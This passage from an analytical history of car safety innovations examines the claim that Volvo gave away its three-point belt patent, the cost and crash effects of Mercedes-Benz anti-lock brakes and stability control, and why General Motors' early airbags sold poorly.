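| Number of drivers | 20,571 | 370 | 459 | 443 |

Any belt was clearly better than none. Taken together, lap and three-point belts cut severe or worse injuries among drivers by 46 per cent, but injuries of all kinds by only 7 per cent. The three-point belt had the best figures in every category, but SWOV found no statistically significant difference between it and the lap belt. A British report by Grime, mentioned in The Press, likewise found little significant difference between three-point and diagonal belts.

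Bohlin replied that the Dutch three-point group probably included many poor belts, meaning the Y-type, and that there were too few serious injuries to support a comparison. The injury counts support his second point. Among drivers and front passengers, 20 of 440 people with lap belts (4.5 per cent) and 25 of 620 with three-point belts (4.0 per cent) had severe or worse injuries. SWOV could rule out a gap of three percentage points or more, but the sample was too small to detect a gap of one point, which would mean about a quarter fewer severe injuries. The Dutch data therefore show that most of the benefit came from wearing some kind of belt, but not how much Bohlin's design added.

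### Getting people to wear it

Most Volvo owners did not wear the belt even after it became standard. If 26 per cent of people wore a belt that halved their injuries, total injuries would fall by only about 13 per cent. In 1977, Bohlin likewise described a belt's value as its effect multiplied by the share of people who use it.

Volvo therefore kept working on comfort. It improved the buckle several times and introduced a reel that let the strap move freely but locked it in an emergency. Among Volvo drivers, the reel raised belt use by about 25 per cent, and a cheaper "fasten seat belt" reminder raised it by 64 per cent. By the time Sweden made wearing belts compulsory in 1975, about 70 per cent of people in the front seats of recent Volvos already wore them. In a 1978 US government survey of 84,000 motorists, 44.6 per cent of Volvo drivers wore belts, compared with 18.5 per cent of drivers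 generally. Some of that gap probably reflects the kind of people who bought Volvos.

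## Did Volvo give its belt patent away, and did rivals then adopt the belt?

Volvo may well have let other carmakers use its belt patent without payment, although the evidence is late and comes mostly from Volvo. According to a popular story, Volvo did this in 1959 because it saw that the belt would save lives, and the belt spread around the world as a result. But the belt did not spread quickly, and a royalty was probably never the main thing holding it back.

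### Where the story comes from

In a January 2009 press release for the belt's fiftieth anniversary, Volvo Cars wrote that the design soon spread throughout the world because the company "immediately made Bohlin's patent available to all car makers". Volvo Group, the truck maker that once owned the car firm, goes further in *The three points that saved one million lives*, describing the patent as "given for free to the world". Volvo Cars' *Debunking 7 myths around safety belts* repeats the phrase and adds that virtually every car had the belt "very soon".

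Many retellings also quote a motive, that the belt "had more value as a free life-saving tool than something to profit from". The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction found the line in a Facebook post of June 2021 and a Reddit post of 2019, and traced it to *Why Volvo gave away the patent for their most important invention* (2024), an article by the British car dealer Arnold Clark that was already online in 2013, when the car website Jalopnik cited it. The dealer was explaining Volvo's reasons in its own words, not quoting anyone at Volvo in 1959. The only person from Volvo quoted in the 2013 retellings is Alan Dessell, a managing director, who praised the decision about half a century later.

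Truth or Fiction nevertheless considered the free patent well documented, based on Volvo's press release, a 2010 History.com entry and a 2019 *Car and Driver* article. According to the article, Volvo took out an "open patent" and would neither enforce it nor charge royalties. "Open patent" is an informal name for a patent whose owner lets others use it for free, and it has no legal meaning. All three sources date from 2009 or later, and the History.com entry and the article may just repeat Volvo's account.

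The accounts also differ on the date. Volvo's word "immediately" implies 1959, but Lemelson-MIT places the decision around 1963, when every new Volvo had front belts. For the United States, the later date makes more sense. Volvo applied for its American patent on 17 August 1959 and received it on 10 July 1962, so before then it had no American patent to give away. American patents then ran for 17 years from the grant, so this one would have lasted until July 1979.

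### The record from the 1960s

No known announcement, licence or court case from the 1960s shows Volvo opening the patent to its rivals or trying to enforce it.

Bohlin was well placed to know whether Volvo gave the patent away, but his 1981 history of Swedish belts never mentions a free patent. It names the competing belt makers, credits several of them with particular improvements, notes that Klippan applied for a patent in 1957 and claims that Volvo "came to found a school" of belt design. The articles about his belt by the DPMA and the Swedish Intellectual Property Office don't mention a free patent either, although both offices handle patents. These omissions are weak evidence against the story, since Bohlin was addressing specialists in crash injuries, who had little reason to care about licence terms. But they leave the claim resting on what Volvo wrote decades later.

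Belt makers did fight over patents. Autoliv's company history, *70 Years of Success*, describes the Swedish belt maker's dispute with Klippan, a competitor it later absorbed. Klippan received a patent for its own three-point belt in 1961. Lindblads Autoservice, the small company that became Autoliv, showed that Saab's rally cars had used three-point belts before Klippan applied, and Klippan lost the patent in 1965. Klippan could then no longer claim the general idea of a three-point belt, which Volvo's narrower patent had never covered.

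These firms were also familiar with licensing. According to Autoliv's history, Lindblads made the power company Vattenfall's diagonal belt under licence. No comparable licence from Volvo, free or paid, has been found.

The best evidence that Volvo let others use its design is how other companies behaved. Klippan switched to Volvo's layout while its own patent was still in force. The Swedish rules of 1966 then ruled out the Y-type and the diagonal belt for seats next to a door, and called for an end to the harness with two shoulder straps. This left anyone selling front belts in Sweden little choice but to make something close to Volvo's. If Volvo had been refusing licences or charging heavily for them, the rules would have given it control over every other carmaker's belts, and Saab or the importers of foreign cars would probably have protested. Bohlin remembered good cooperation between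 the authorities and the industry in this period.

This reasoning is circumstantial, and a cheap paid licence would fit the facts about as well as a free one. Volvo probably wasn't stopping other companies from using the design, at least by the mid-1960s. Nobody has shown when it decided to allow this, whether it told anyone, or what terms it set. A letter from Volvo to Saab or Klippan stating the terms would settle the question.

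### How quickly rivals took up the belt

A free patent should have had its fastest effect in Sweden, where belts were already popular. The DPMA reports that by 1961 more than three-quarters of new cars in Sweden had them, and in 1962 the road authority estimated that over 60 per cent of all Swedish cars had some kind of belt in the front seats. Bohlin thought that Volvo's decision to make belts standard had pushed its competitors and encouraged other motorists to install them.

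But the belts they installed were mostly diagonal ones. Bohlin writes that until the mid-1960s the three-point belt was "almost entirely installed in VOLVO cars". Rivals and their customers had accepted belts, but for about five years they preferred the simpler kind that Volvo had dropped.

Much of this depended on the belt makers, who supplied the carmakers and also sold belts directly to motorists. Saab used Klippan's designs instead of developing its own. Klippan concentrated on the diagonal belt from 1958, in both Sweden and Germany, and moved gradually to the Y-type in the early 1960s before adopting Volvo's layout. Elsewhere the Y-type lasted longer. Bohlin believed that the poorer three-point belts were still quite common in Europe between 1968 and 1970, and that they were the most common type in the crashes studied by a research team in Birmingham, England, whose critical report on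 belts with reels appeared in 1975.

Volvo Cars' anniversary text *A Million Lives Saved Since Volvo Invented the Three-Point Safety Belt* (2009) repeats the claim about the patent but concedes that the belt "did not make an immediate breakthrough". Customers resisted it, partly because they remembered the two-point belt as awkward. Volvo hired a racing driver, Orvar Aspholm, to roll cars over in front of crowds at up to 49 miles per hour and climb out unhurt. Bohlin and Bertil Aldman, the doctor who headed Sweden's belt-testing authority, went on a lecture tour of the United States and met what the company calls "a negative car industry". By this account, acceptance began to grow only in 1967, when Volvo presented its study of 28,000 accidents.

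Bohlin's accounts are consistent with slow adoption by rivals. In 1977 he wrote that many other manufacturers had adopted some of the features once unique to Volvo, "partly due to regulations". In 1981, about two decades after the belt first appeared, he said that most had adopted them, "more or less".

### Was a royalty what held rivals back?

Carmakers were no quicker to adopt belts that were free of patent fees, which suggests that fees were not the obstacle. Bohlin pointed out that a Frenchman named Leveau had patented a harness with lap and chest straps in 1903. That patent had expired long before 1959, and no carmaker had made the harness standard equipment. The plain lap belt was also old, and American firms still sold it as an option until the mid-1960s.

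Carmakers gave other reasons at the time, including weak demand and the fear of frightening motorists. Frederic Donner, the head of General Motors, told a Senate hearing in 1965 that safety devices had to remain optional "until a very high proportion of the customers select the item", unless there were compelling reasons to make them standard. The quotation comes from the Cry Wolf Project, a website that collects industry arguments against regulation, which took it from a 1997 report by an environmental group. Donner was speaking about seat belts and turn signals in general, not Volvo's design, but his argument was about demand, not royalties.

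A royalty would probably have mattered little, by a rough calculation. Ronan put the cost of a lap belt at about $5. Suppose that a three-point belt cost $10 and that Volvo had asked for a 5 per cent royalty. A carmaker would have paid 50 cents a belt, or one dollar for the front pair, on top of $20 for the belts. Waiving that dollar would hardly have persuaded a firm unwilling to spend the $20. A firm that objected to the royalty could have used the Y-type belt instead, as many did.

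Still, a patent can do harm without a high price. Volvo competed with the firms that would have needed its permission, and it could have refused them, kept them waiting or demanded something in return. The risk would have grown once governments began to require belts, because carmakers could no longer leave them out. Regulators might also have hesitated to write rules around one company's property. So if Volvo did open its patent, the decision may have mattered most in the later 1960s, when it would have made Volvo's design easier to require by law, but I know of no official from the period who said so.

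Bohlin himself credited the accident data that Volvo had also shared. He wrote that the 1967 study played "a decisive role" when American officials were deciding whether to keep a new requirement for shoulder belts, and again when Australian governments were considering laws that made people wear belts. He was not a neutral judge of his own paper, and he qualified the claim with "as far as I understand". But the data addressed the doubts that carmakers and the public had expressed, which a free licence would not have done.

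### What a patent pledge binds its maker to

Today a company in Volvo's position might publish a patent pledge, a public promise either not to enforce a patent or to license it free or on stated terms. The company still owns the patent and keeps paying its maintenance fees. In *Tesla Motors and the Rise of Non-ICT Patent Pledges* (2014), the American law professor Jorge Contreras describes such pledges as voluntary commitments not to use patent rights to the fullest extent of the law. He notes that most came from computing and telecommunications firms, which wanted to assure others that they could safely build on a shared technology. His examples show how much a pledge's effect depends on its wording.

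| Firm | What it promised | What the promise left out |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not to assert about 500 patents against open source software | Use of the same patents in other products |
| Monsanto | Not to enforce seed patents where traces reach a farmer's field by accident | Deliberate planting |
| Southern California Edison | A royalty-free licence to anyone under patents from one application on "smart" electricity meters | The firm's other patents |
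| Tesla | Not to start patent lawsuits against anyone who uses its technology "in good faith" | A definition of good faith |

Southern California Edison's promise is narrow but firm, because a licence gives the user a definite permission. Tesla's covers all its patents but is much vaguer. Elon Musk, Tesla's head, announced it in a blog post in June 2014, and Contreras reports that some people praised it while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. Tesla later published a definition on its website, under which a firm loses the protection if it asserts a patent or other intellectual property against Tesla, asserts a patent against anyone else over electric-vehicle technology, challenges one of Tesla's patents or sells a knock-off of its products. In effect, a carmaker that accepts the offer gives up much of the use of its own patents, so the arrangement is closer to a cross-licence than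 to a gift.

Courts may hold a company to a pledge that others have relied on, but they need to know what the company promised, and nobody has produced the text of a Volvo pledge. A competitor in 1960 would have wanted to know whether the permission covered every country and Volvo's later improvements to the buckle and reel, and whether a future chairman could withdraw it.

Users also have to know that a pledge exists. IBM and twelve other firms placed 248 patents on environmental inventions in the Eco-Patent Commons, a pool free for anyone to use that opened in 2008 and closed in 2016. Researchers who tracked later patents found no sign that the pool had made anyone more likely to build on these inventions. When they asked inventors who had cited the pledged patents, none of those who replied had known that the patents were free.

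Mercedes-Benz also held patents on safety inventions, including the crumple zone, a front or rear section that folds in a crash to absorb energy, and it worked on the airbag for years. It is not established whether Mercedes-Benz enforced its patents. The absence of a famous lawsuit would prove little, because rivals may have paid to use the inventions, traded patents of their own or found another way to build the parts. Without a licence or pledge to examine, Mercedes-Benz cannot be counted as a second carmaker that gave its safety patents away.

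### The smog-control licence

In 1955 American carmakers in the Automobile Manufacturers Association signed a cross-licence that let them use, free of charge, each other's patents on devices that reduce air pollution from cars. Los Angeles in particular wanted these devices because of its smog. The US government later accused the carmakers of using the agreement to hold the technology back.

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the association and the four main American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed not to compete on pollution control and to install new devices only on a date that suited them all. According to the complaint, they agreed to tell California that exhaust controls were impossible before the 1967 models. The carmakers fitted the controls to their 1966 models after the state approved devices from outside manufacturers. They denied wrongdoing, and the case ended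 that October in a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. There was no trial, so no court ruled on whether the allegations were true. The decree barred the carmakers from agreeing to delay pollution controls and required them to license the shared patents to outsiders for free.

Free sharing could plausibly have had this effect. Normally a firm that develops a better device can charge its rivals for it or sell it alone for a while. Under the cross-licence it had to let them use the device immediately and for free, so each firm had reason to leave the cost of research to another. A firm could still have gained by fitting the device first, but the alleged agreement on a common date removed that reward too. Buyers gave firms little incentive, because cleaner exhaust mostly benefits other people.

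Volvo developed the belt and put it in its cars before its rivals used the design, so it kept whatever reputation came with being first. It had no agreement with other carmakers about when to install belts. If it shared the patent as it says it did, its rivals were still free to compete, whereas a free exchange of patents among all the main firms before any of them has acted can give them a reason to wait.

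### The 2019 release of crash research

In 2019 Volvo began a second, better-documented sharing effort called Equal Vehicles for All, or E.V.A. Volvo Cars' *Safety is in our DNA* describes it as a free release of more than 50 years of research into how real crashes affect people of different shapes and sizes in different seating positions. Volvo argues that a car should protect everyone, not only people built like the average crash-test dummy. *Car and Driver*, as quoted by Truth or Fiction, reported that Volvo would share the research and its computer modelling with universities and other carmakers.

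Rivals can learn from published findings without a licence, so the questions about the belt patent hardly apply to such findings. Volvo's website for outside developers, for example, carries scans of Bohlin's 1977 and 1981 papers. Both had already appeared in conference proceedings, so the scans made them easier to find but disclosed nothing new.

A competitor that wants to use Volvo's research still has to redesign its own seats, belts and body structure and pay for the tests. It also has to judge how far the results apply to its cars, because Volvo's accident investigators have mainly studied crashes involving Volvos.

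## What did Mercedes-Benz's anti-lock brakes cost buyers, and did they save lives?

Mercedes-Benz began selling anti-lock brakes (ABS) in December 1978. They were expensive, but unlike Volvo's cheap seat belt, which worked only if people put it on, they needed no preparation from the driver. They were also easy to demonstrate, because anyone could watch a car with ABS steer round an obstacle while a car without it slid into the obstacle. ABS did very well on the test track but had almost no net effect on deaths on American roads.

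### How a locked wheel loses its steering

A tyre can steer a car only while it rolls. When the driver turns the steering wheel, the front tyres point slightly away from the direction of travel, and the road pushes them sideways. If the driver brakes so hard that the front wheels lock, or stop rotating, the tyres slide. Friction then acts directly against the slide, whichever way the tyres point, so the car carries on in a straight line. If the rear wheels lock, the car can spin.

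Driving instructors taught people to pump the pedal, but few remembered to do it in an emergency. According to Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, an evaluation for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety agency, the average driver brakes either too timidly or so hard that the wheels lock. Anti-lock brakes do the pumping for him:

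1. Sensors measure how fast each wheel is turning.
2. An electronic control unit checks the readings. A wheel that slows too quickly is about to lock.
3. The unit opens a valve that lowers the brake pressure on that wheel, and the wheel speeds up again.
4. The pressure returns and the cycle repeats, many times a second, for as long as the driver keeps his foot down.

### Earlier systems and the digital control unit

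The idea of anti-lock brakes was half a century old by 1978. Karl Wessel patented a brake regulator in Germany in 1928 but never built it. Anti-skid systems worked on aircraft by 1952 and on railways by 1954. Cars were harder because the mechanical sensors of the time had to stay accurate through bends, bumps, dirt and heat.

Mercedes-Benz calls its 1978 system a world first, but other firms had already sold anti-lock brakes. Zwischengas' *The anti-lock braking system and its development over many decades*, an article on a classic-car website, lists the British Jensen FF, which used a mechanical system from Dunlop, and two American luxury cars of the early 1970s, a Lincoln and Chrysler's Imperial. The Imperial offered the Sure Brake system, made by the supplier Bendix. Citroën planned to introduce anti-lock brakes at about the same time but postponed them. AutoBuzz's *40 years since the introduction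 of ABS in the W116 Mercedes-Benz S-Class* says the mechanical systems never reached large-scale production because they were expensive and unreliable.

Mercedes-Benz had a working system of its own by 1970, developed with Teldix, an electronics firm in Heidelberg. The two companies had solved the sensor problem in 1967 with pickups that measured wheel speed by magnetic induction, without touching the wheel. The press responded enthusiastically when Mercedes-Benz showed the system on its test track in December 1970, but the company took eight more years to put anti-lock brakes on sale.

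The delay came from the electronics. The 1970 control unit was analogue, with complicated circuits made of many separate parts, any of which could fail. Integrated circuits, which put many components on one chip, made a small, robust digital replacement possible. The Auto Channel's *ABS* (2009), a history from the company's home city of Stuttgart, reports that the supplier Bosch needed five years to deliver the first digital unit for testing. The digital unit had fewer parts that could fail, and the new system also controlled the rear wheels. Jürgen Paul, who led the project at Mercedes-Benz, later called the choice of digital electronics the breakthrough.

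### What buyers paid, and how many bought

Mercedes-Benz first offered ABS in 1978 as an option on its largest saloon, the S-Class, for DM 2,217.60. That was roughly $1,200 at the exchange rate of the time, compared with the $9 Ford had charged for seat belts in 1956. The exact share of the car's price depends on what the S-Class cost in 1978, but a later model gives a rough idea. The mid-sized 260 E cost DM 39,957 in December 1984, according to Mercedes-Benz's *260 E*, an entry in the company's public archive, and the 1978 surcharge would have been 5.5 per cent of that. The share varied a good deal within the S-Class, because the top model, the 450 SEL 6.9, cost more than twice as much as the 350 SE.

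The company's histories contain no figure for how many S-Class buyers ordered ABS in the first years, but The Auto Channel reports that a million Mercedes-Benz cars with ABS were on the road after ten years. Mercedes-Benz's *116 series S Class Saloons 1972 1980* puts S-Class production at 473,035 cars over those eight years. At that rate, the company would have built about 600,000 S-Class cars in ten years, so even if every S-Class buyer had ordered ABS, several hundred thousand buyers of cheaper models must also have had it. They would have got it either as an option, which the company extended to all its cars in 1980, or later as standard equipment.

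Mercedes-Benz evidently made ABS standard on some models in 1984, on others such as the 260 E in 1986, and on the whole range only in 1992, 14 years after the launch. Sources give different dates for the change. The Auto Channel dates standard ABS on Mercedes-Benz cars in general to 1984. One Zwischengas article gives 1984 as the year ABS first became standard, but the same publication's history of the technology gives 1986. *Saubere Vollbremsung für 2217,60 DM*, from the German motoring news service Auto-Medienportal, dates standard ABS on every model to October 1992. The archive entry for the 260 E helps to reconcile these dates, since ABS was optional on that car until September 1986 and standard afterwards.

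Buyers still paid for ABS after it became standard. The price of the 260 E rose by DM 4,549, or 11 per cent, between December 1985 and September 1986, while the other increases on its price list were about 3 per cent or less. The catalytic converter became standard in the same month as ABS, so ABS accounts for only part of the rise.

### Bosch's other customers

For a short time the S-Class was the only car in the world with the new system. But the control unit was made by Bosch, which supplied parts to many carmakers. Bosch could hardly have recovered the cost of five years of development from the sales of one luxury saloon, so it had good reason to look for other customers. A second supplier, Teves, owned by the American company ITT, later sold anti-lock brakes too.

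Kahane and Dang record that some Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Lincoln models in the United States had four-wheel anti-lock brakes as standard equipment in 1985. General Motors made them standard on most of its cars in 1991 and 1992, and from 1994 at least 55 per cent of new cars sold in the country had them.

### On the test track

Between 1988 and 1991 NHTSA tested 14 vehicles with four-wheel ABS at a track in Ohio. Its drivers made emergency stops in a straight line with the system on, then repeated them with it off. No vehicle turned off its line in the 494 stops with ABS, but this happened in about half the stops without it.

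| Surface | Stops in which the car turned, ABS off | Stopping distance with ABS |
|---|---|---|
| Dry concrete | 6 of 46 | 5% shorter |
| Wet asphalt or concrete | 106 of 276 | 14% shorter |
| Wet road sealant | 72 of 88 | 43% shorter |
| Wet epoxy | 32 of 42 | 10% shorter |
| Gravel | 24 of 41 | 28% longer |

ABS lengthens stops on gravel because it keeps the wheels rolling. A locked wheel pushes up a wedge of loose stones that helps stop the car. The same happens in fresh snow. The vehicles with ABS passed every test that combined hard braking with a bend or a lane change.

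Expert drivers made these stops and knew what was coming. Researchers who had studied German accidents predicted that universal ABS would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15 per cent, but they assumed that drivers would otherwise behave as before.

### The Munich taxis

Some psychologists doubted that anti-lock brakes (ABS) would save lives. According to the theory of risk homeostasis, people accept a certain level of risk, and if their cars become safer, they drive less carefully until the risk returns to that level. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* reports a test of this theory on taxi drivers in Munich. The researchers randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without ABS. This avoided a weakness of Volvo's belt studies, in which careful people may have chosen to wear belts.

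The researchers collected accident records from 1981 to 1983. The two groups had about the same overall accident rate but different kinds of accident. In 1985 and 1986 the researchers studied the drivers' behavior and identified six ways in which drivers used up the safety margin, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

Auto-Medienportal dismisses the study as wrong from the outset because it covered only about 50 drivers for a short time. The objection to its size is fair. If each group had 100 accidents, chance alone would often produce a gap of 10 to 15 between them, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. It is good evidence against a large fall in accidents but weak evidence against a small one.

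Support for the behavioural explanation is mixed. NHTSA later measured the speeds of passing cars in the United States and found that those with ABS were slightly faster at every site, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Insurance claims and fatal crashes

In January 1994 the Highway Loss Data Institute, a research body funded by American insurers, compared damage claims for 1992 models that came with anti-lock brakes to claims for the 1991 versions, which lacked them. It found little or no difference. Many of the claims came from low-speed collisions that anti-lock brakes could not have prevented, so a benefit in serious crashes might not have shown up.

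A Swedish study later that year found that cars with ABS hit other vehicles less often, relative to how often they ran off the road. NHTSA found the same pattern in fatal American crashes between 1989 and 1993. It compared cars that had run off the road with cars that had collided with other vehicles on dry roads, which ABS should hardly affect. In the last two model years without ABS, 431 cars had run off the road and 1,021 were in the comparison group, a ratio of 0.42. In the first two years with ABS, the numbers were 463 and 858, a ratio of 0.54, 28 per cent higher. ABS also reduced fatal collisions on wet roads and with pedestrians, but the extra deaths off the road nearly cancelled this out.

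The result baffled the researchers, because track tests had suggested that ABS would keep cars on the road. One theory was that the vibrating pedal frightened drivers into lifting their foot, or that they pumped it from habit. Another was that ABS let panicking drivers swerve off the road when locked wheels would have kept them sliding straight on. NHTSA interviewed owners, reviewed crashes and tested ordinary drivers in a simulator, but the only problem it could identify was that people did not yet know how to use the brakes. From 1995 the agency and the industry taught drivers to "stomp, stay, and steer". A 2002 study by Harless and Hoffer, summarised by Kahane and Dang, traced the early increase almost entirely to drivers who had been drinking, and found that it had disappeared by 1996.

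Kahane and Dang then used American data from 1995 to 2007, a much larger set than the earlier studies had. They found that fatal crashes were 1 per cent lower among cars with ABS than among the same makes and models without it, with a margin of error from 4 per cent lower to 2 per cent higher. Fatal run-off-road crashes were still 9 per cent higher with ABS, even after years of public education, and 34 per cent higher on wet, snowy or icy roads, where ABS is needed most. Fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and animals were 13 per cent lower. Kahane and Dang say they have no convincing explanation for the increase in run-off-road crashes.

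The same study found that ABS cut crashes overall by 6 per cent in cars and 8 per cent in light trucks and vans, and nonfatal injury crashes by about as much. On wet, snowy or icy roads, cars with ABS were at fault in 37 per cent fewer collisions with other vehicles. The brakes therefore prevented a good deal of damage and injury, but buyers who paid for them mainly to avoid being killed got very little for their money, at least on this evidence, which comes from American roads and from cars built years after the first S-Class with ABS.

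People outside the car also benefited. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, another American insurers' body, found in 1996 that cars with ABS were more often in crashes that killed their own occupants, and less often in crashes that killed pedestrians or people in cars without ABS. Matthes (2010), an economist in Dresden, found in German accident data that ABS and stability control reduce the damage in accidents that other drivers cause. He concluded that, because of this external benefit, buyers would probably demand too little of both systems without regulation.

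Between 1999 and 2003, several carmakers that had fitted ABS as standard made it optional again on some models, and its share of new American cars fell. In 1996, NHTSA had shelved the idea of requiring ABS because it could not show a net benefit.

### Stability control and the A-Class

Electronic stability control (ESC), which Mercedes-Benz sells as ESP, uses the sensors and valves of anti-lock brakes to correct skids. It compares the driver's steering with the car's actual movement. If the car starts to skid, the system brakes one or more wheels to pull it back into line, and it can also reduce engine power. Unlike anti-lock brakes, which work only when the driver brakes, ESC can act before the driver notices the skid.

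Bosch was again the supplier. Anton van Zanten, who developed the system there, recalls in Mercedes-Benz's *An immensely important invention* that the work took about ten years and that no carmaker wanted the system at first. Mercedes-Benz introduced it in 1995 on its most expensive models.

Two years later the company's new small car, the A-Class, tipped over in the "elk test", a sudden swerve like one made to avoid an animal in the road. Mercedes-Benz then extended stability control to its cheaper cars, and by autumn 1999, four years after its introduction, the system was standard on every car the company made. ABS had taken 14 years. Stability control spread faster partly because by 1995 every Mercedes-Benz already had the anti-lock hardware that the system needs. The A-Class's failure had also been public, and a carmaker known for safety could not easily sell the remedy as an extra.

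The crash figures for ESC were far better than those for ABS. The table gives the change in fatal crashes that Kahane and Dang report for each system. Their figures for ESC come from an earlier NHTSA study, which compared vehicles that had both systems with vehicles of the same models that had only ABS.

| Change in fatal crashes (%) | ABS | ESC added to ABS | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, all fatal crashes | −1 | −14 | −15 |
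| Cars, running off the road | +9 | −36 | −30 |
| Light trucks and vans, all fatal crashes | +1 | −28 | −27 |
| Light trucks and vans, running off the road | +6 | −70 | −68 |

Kahane and Dang caution that the ESC estimates were early, with data only up to 2004. The early figures for ABS differed from the later ones, which were better. The estimated ESC effects are large enough that the benefit would still be substantial after a sizeable correction.

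NHTSA never required anti-lock brakes in cars by name, but it did require electronic stability control (ESC) in all new cars by September 2011. Every ESC system included anti-lock brakes, so every new American car now has them.

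## Why did airbags fail at General Motors and succeed at Mercedes-Benz?

Mercedes-Benz began selling an airbag in the S-Class two years after its anti-lock brakes. General Motors had already sold 10,243 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976, according to *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), a history of airbag regulation. The Mercedes company history reprinted in LACar's *40 Years Ago* (2020) is therefore wrong to call the S-Class airbag the first driver's airbag in a production car. Ford had built 831 Mercurys with passenger airbags even earlier than GM, for the 1972 model year. Albaum sat on the board of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, worked for an insurer that campaigned for airbags, and says he is not neutral, but nobody disputes that GM sold airbags before Mercedes.

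According to Carlist.my's *How GM Pioneered Airbags And Then Lost It All To Mercedes-Benz* (2017), Mercedes-Benz justifies its claim on the grounds that it never stopped offering the airbag, and in the United States it claims only the first airbag patent, in 1971. That is also doubtful, because Walter Linderer of Munich applied for a patent on an inflatable cushion in 1951 and the American John Hetrick did so in 1952. Neither had a good enough sensor or a gas source that could fill the cushion in time.

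### How an airbag works

An airbag has to fill before the driver reaches the steering wheel. In the earlier example, a car hits a wall at 50 km/h, crumples by 0.6 metres and stops in 86 milliseconds (thousandths of a second). Relative to the car, an unbelted driver moves forward by ½ × 161 × *t*² metres, which is 3 centimetres after 20 milliseconds, 13 after 40 and 29 after 60. If the wheel is 30 centimetres from his chest, he hits it after about 61 milliseconds.

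1. Sensors measure how sharply the car is slowing. The bag fires only above a threshold, equivalent to a change in speed of about 10 mph according to Science Serving Society, the website of the traffic researcher Leonard Evans. In this example the system has roughly 10 milliseconds to decide.
2. A propellant charge burns and releases gas, mostly nitrogen in the early bags. If it fills a 65-litre bag in 30 milliseconds, the gas flows in at about two cubic metres a second. The front of the bag moves perhaps 25 centimetres towards the driver in that time, an average of 30 km/h.
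3. After 40 milliseconds the bag is full and the driver sinks into it. Gas escapes through vents or through the weave of the fabric, so the bag gives way under him. A sealed bag would throw him back.

At best, the driver then stops over the 17 centimetres between him and the wheel plus the 17 centimetres that the car has still to travel. His deceleration is about 29 g, against 197 g for a driver who hits a bare dashboard. A perfectly snug belt would do better, at 16 g, but the bag spreads the force over more of the body, protects the head and needs no action from the driver.

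### General Motors' three model years

American regulators liked airbags because so few people wore seat belts. In 1969 the government proposed to require airbags, and it later widened the proposal to any "passive restraint", meaning one that protects people without their doing anything. GM's president, Edward Cole, was the strongest supporter of airbags among the big carmakers. In 1973 GM built 1,000 Chevrolets with airbags for company fleets. It left out the seat belts, and the insurer Allstate added them to the cars it bought.

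GM had much larger plans for the public, but quickly scaled them back. The table combines Albaum's figures with those in *Passive Restraint Systems; The Bag and the Belt*, a 1982 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

| Date | Cars with airbags |
|---|---|
| 1970 | Promise to equip every GM car by 1975 |
| Early 1973 | Plan for 100,000 in model year 1974 and a million in 1975 |
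| August 1973 | Plan for 50,000 in 1974 and 100,000 in 1975 |
| 1974 to 1976 | 10,243 sold |

GM blamed its first airbag cutback on the government, which had not settled the details of its crash-test dummy. After that, GM could build 100,000 a year but sold about 3,400.

The option was available on most large Buicks, Oldsmobiles and Cadillacs, with bags for both the driver and the front passenger. It cost $225, according to Car Safety Dance's 2015 blog post *The first airbag*. GM told regulators in 1975 that it lost $250 on every set and had already spent $60 million on the programme. The $60 million comes to almost $6,000 for each car sold with airbags, enough to buy many of those cars.

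GM introduced airbags at a bad time. The oil crisis that began in late 1973 cut sales of large cars, the only ones it sold with airbags. GM also presented the airbag partly as a convenience, because 1974 cars without one had to have an interlock, a device that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. Drivers hated the interlock, and in October 1974 a new law ended the requirement, which removed one reason to pay for an airbag.

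Dealers did little to sell airbags. Albert Karr of the *Wall Street Journal* met resistance when he tried to buy a car with them in 1976, and his survey found that many dealers knew little about airbags and discouraged customers who asked. Cole, who had retired, told Karr that a carmaker has to create a desire for such an option, and answered "No" when asked whether GM had done so. His successor as president, E. M. Estes, admitted on television in 1979 that the company "didn't really push" airbags.

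GM blamed its customers. It surveyed 475 buyers of full-size 1975 Oldsmobiles and found that 68 per cent had some awareness of the airbag option, 11 per cent had considered it and 3 per cent had bought it. GM took this as proof that the public did not want airbags. But about a quarter of the people who considered one bought it, a respectable share for an expensive new option. Far more people had heard of airbags but never considered ordering one, and salesmen can reach those people. Ford had got seat belts into 11 per cent of its 1956 cars with the help of $7 million of advertising.

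Booz, Allen and Hamilton's *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System Marketing* (1983), written for NHTSA, attributed the failure to uncommitted dealers and to doubts among buyers that GM's market research had missed. It found no evidence that GM itself lacked commitment, despite what Estes had said. I find it hard to separate the dealers' commitment from GM's, since a company that wants to sell an option usually makes sure its dealers know about it. GM made a film about airbags for its dealers in 1973, but few seem to have seen it.

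By 1975 GM had decided to stop offering airbags after the 1976 models, citing poor sales and its move to smaller cars. It was also fighting the proposed rule, which it said would cost $400 million more and eliminate over 100,000 jobs. Poor sales helped its case. When William Coleman, the Secretary of Transportation, reopened the question in 1976, he cited GM's 10,000 airbag cars as a sign that the public did not accept passive restraints. That December he said he was convinced that airbags worked, but he declined to require them because he expected most Americans to reject them. Failure therefore hurt GM less than it would have hurt a firm with no rule to fight, though this doesn't show that GM wanted its airbag option to fail.

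GM again promised airbags for its large 1982 cars and again withdrew the promise. Nader complained about the reversal at the time in *Is GM Full of Hot Air?*

### The Mercedes-Benz airbag

Mercedes-Benz took up the airbag in 1966, began testing gas generators in 1967 and applied for its patent in October 1971. By its own count, it needed about 250 crash tests and more than 2,500 sled tests. Carlist.my reports that German law treated the airbag as an explosive device, so the engineers had to qualify to handle explosives, and that in 1972 the company built a chamber for setting off the bags.

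GM sold its airbags after a death during American tests in the early 1970s, and Volvo was running airbag cars in Allstate's fleet in the mid-1970s. This contradicts a 2010 Mercedes-Benz press release, reprinted in Autoblog's *The airbag turns 30* (2010), which claims that the death made practically every other carmaker stop work on airbags and that only Mercedes-Benz "continued to believe".

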